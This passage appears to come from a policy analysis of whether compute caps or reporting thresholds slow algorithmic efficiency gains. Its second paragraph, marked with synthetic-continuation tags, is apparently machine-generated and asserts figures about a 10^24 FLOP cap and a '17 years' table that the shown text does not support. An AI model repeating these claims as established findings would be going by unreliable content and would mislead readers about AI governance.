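If gains depend on scale, a cap on compute would also slow algorithmic progress, and the margin would last longer. But this applies only to rules that stop developers from training larger models. A rule that only requires them to report or test models above the threshold doesn't limit compute, so efficiency could keep improving as before. Large developers, which such a rule already covers, would still benefit most from these improvements.

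Even a strict cap at $10^{24}$ FLOP would leave developers with most of the benefit of known scale-dependent methods, because the Transformer's estimated advantage is already very large at that scale. The cap could prevent larger gains, but it wouldn't slow progress to the rate seen at $10^{16}$ FLOP. The 17 years in the table is therefore far too optimistic for a threshold this high.
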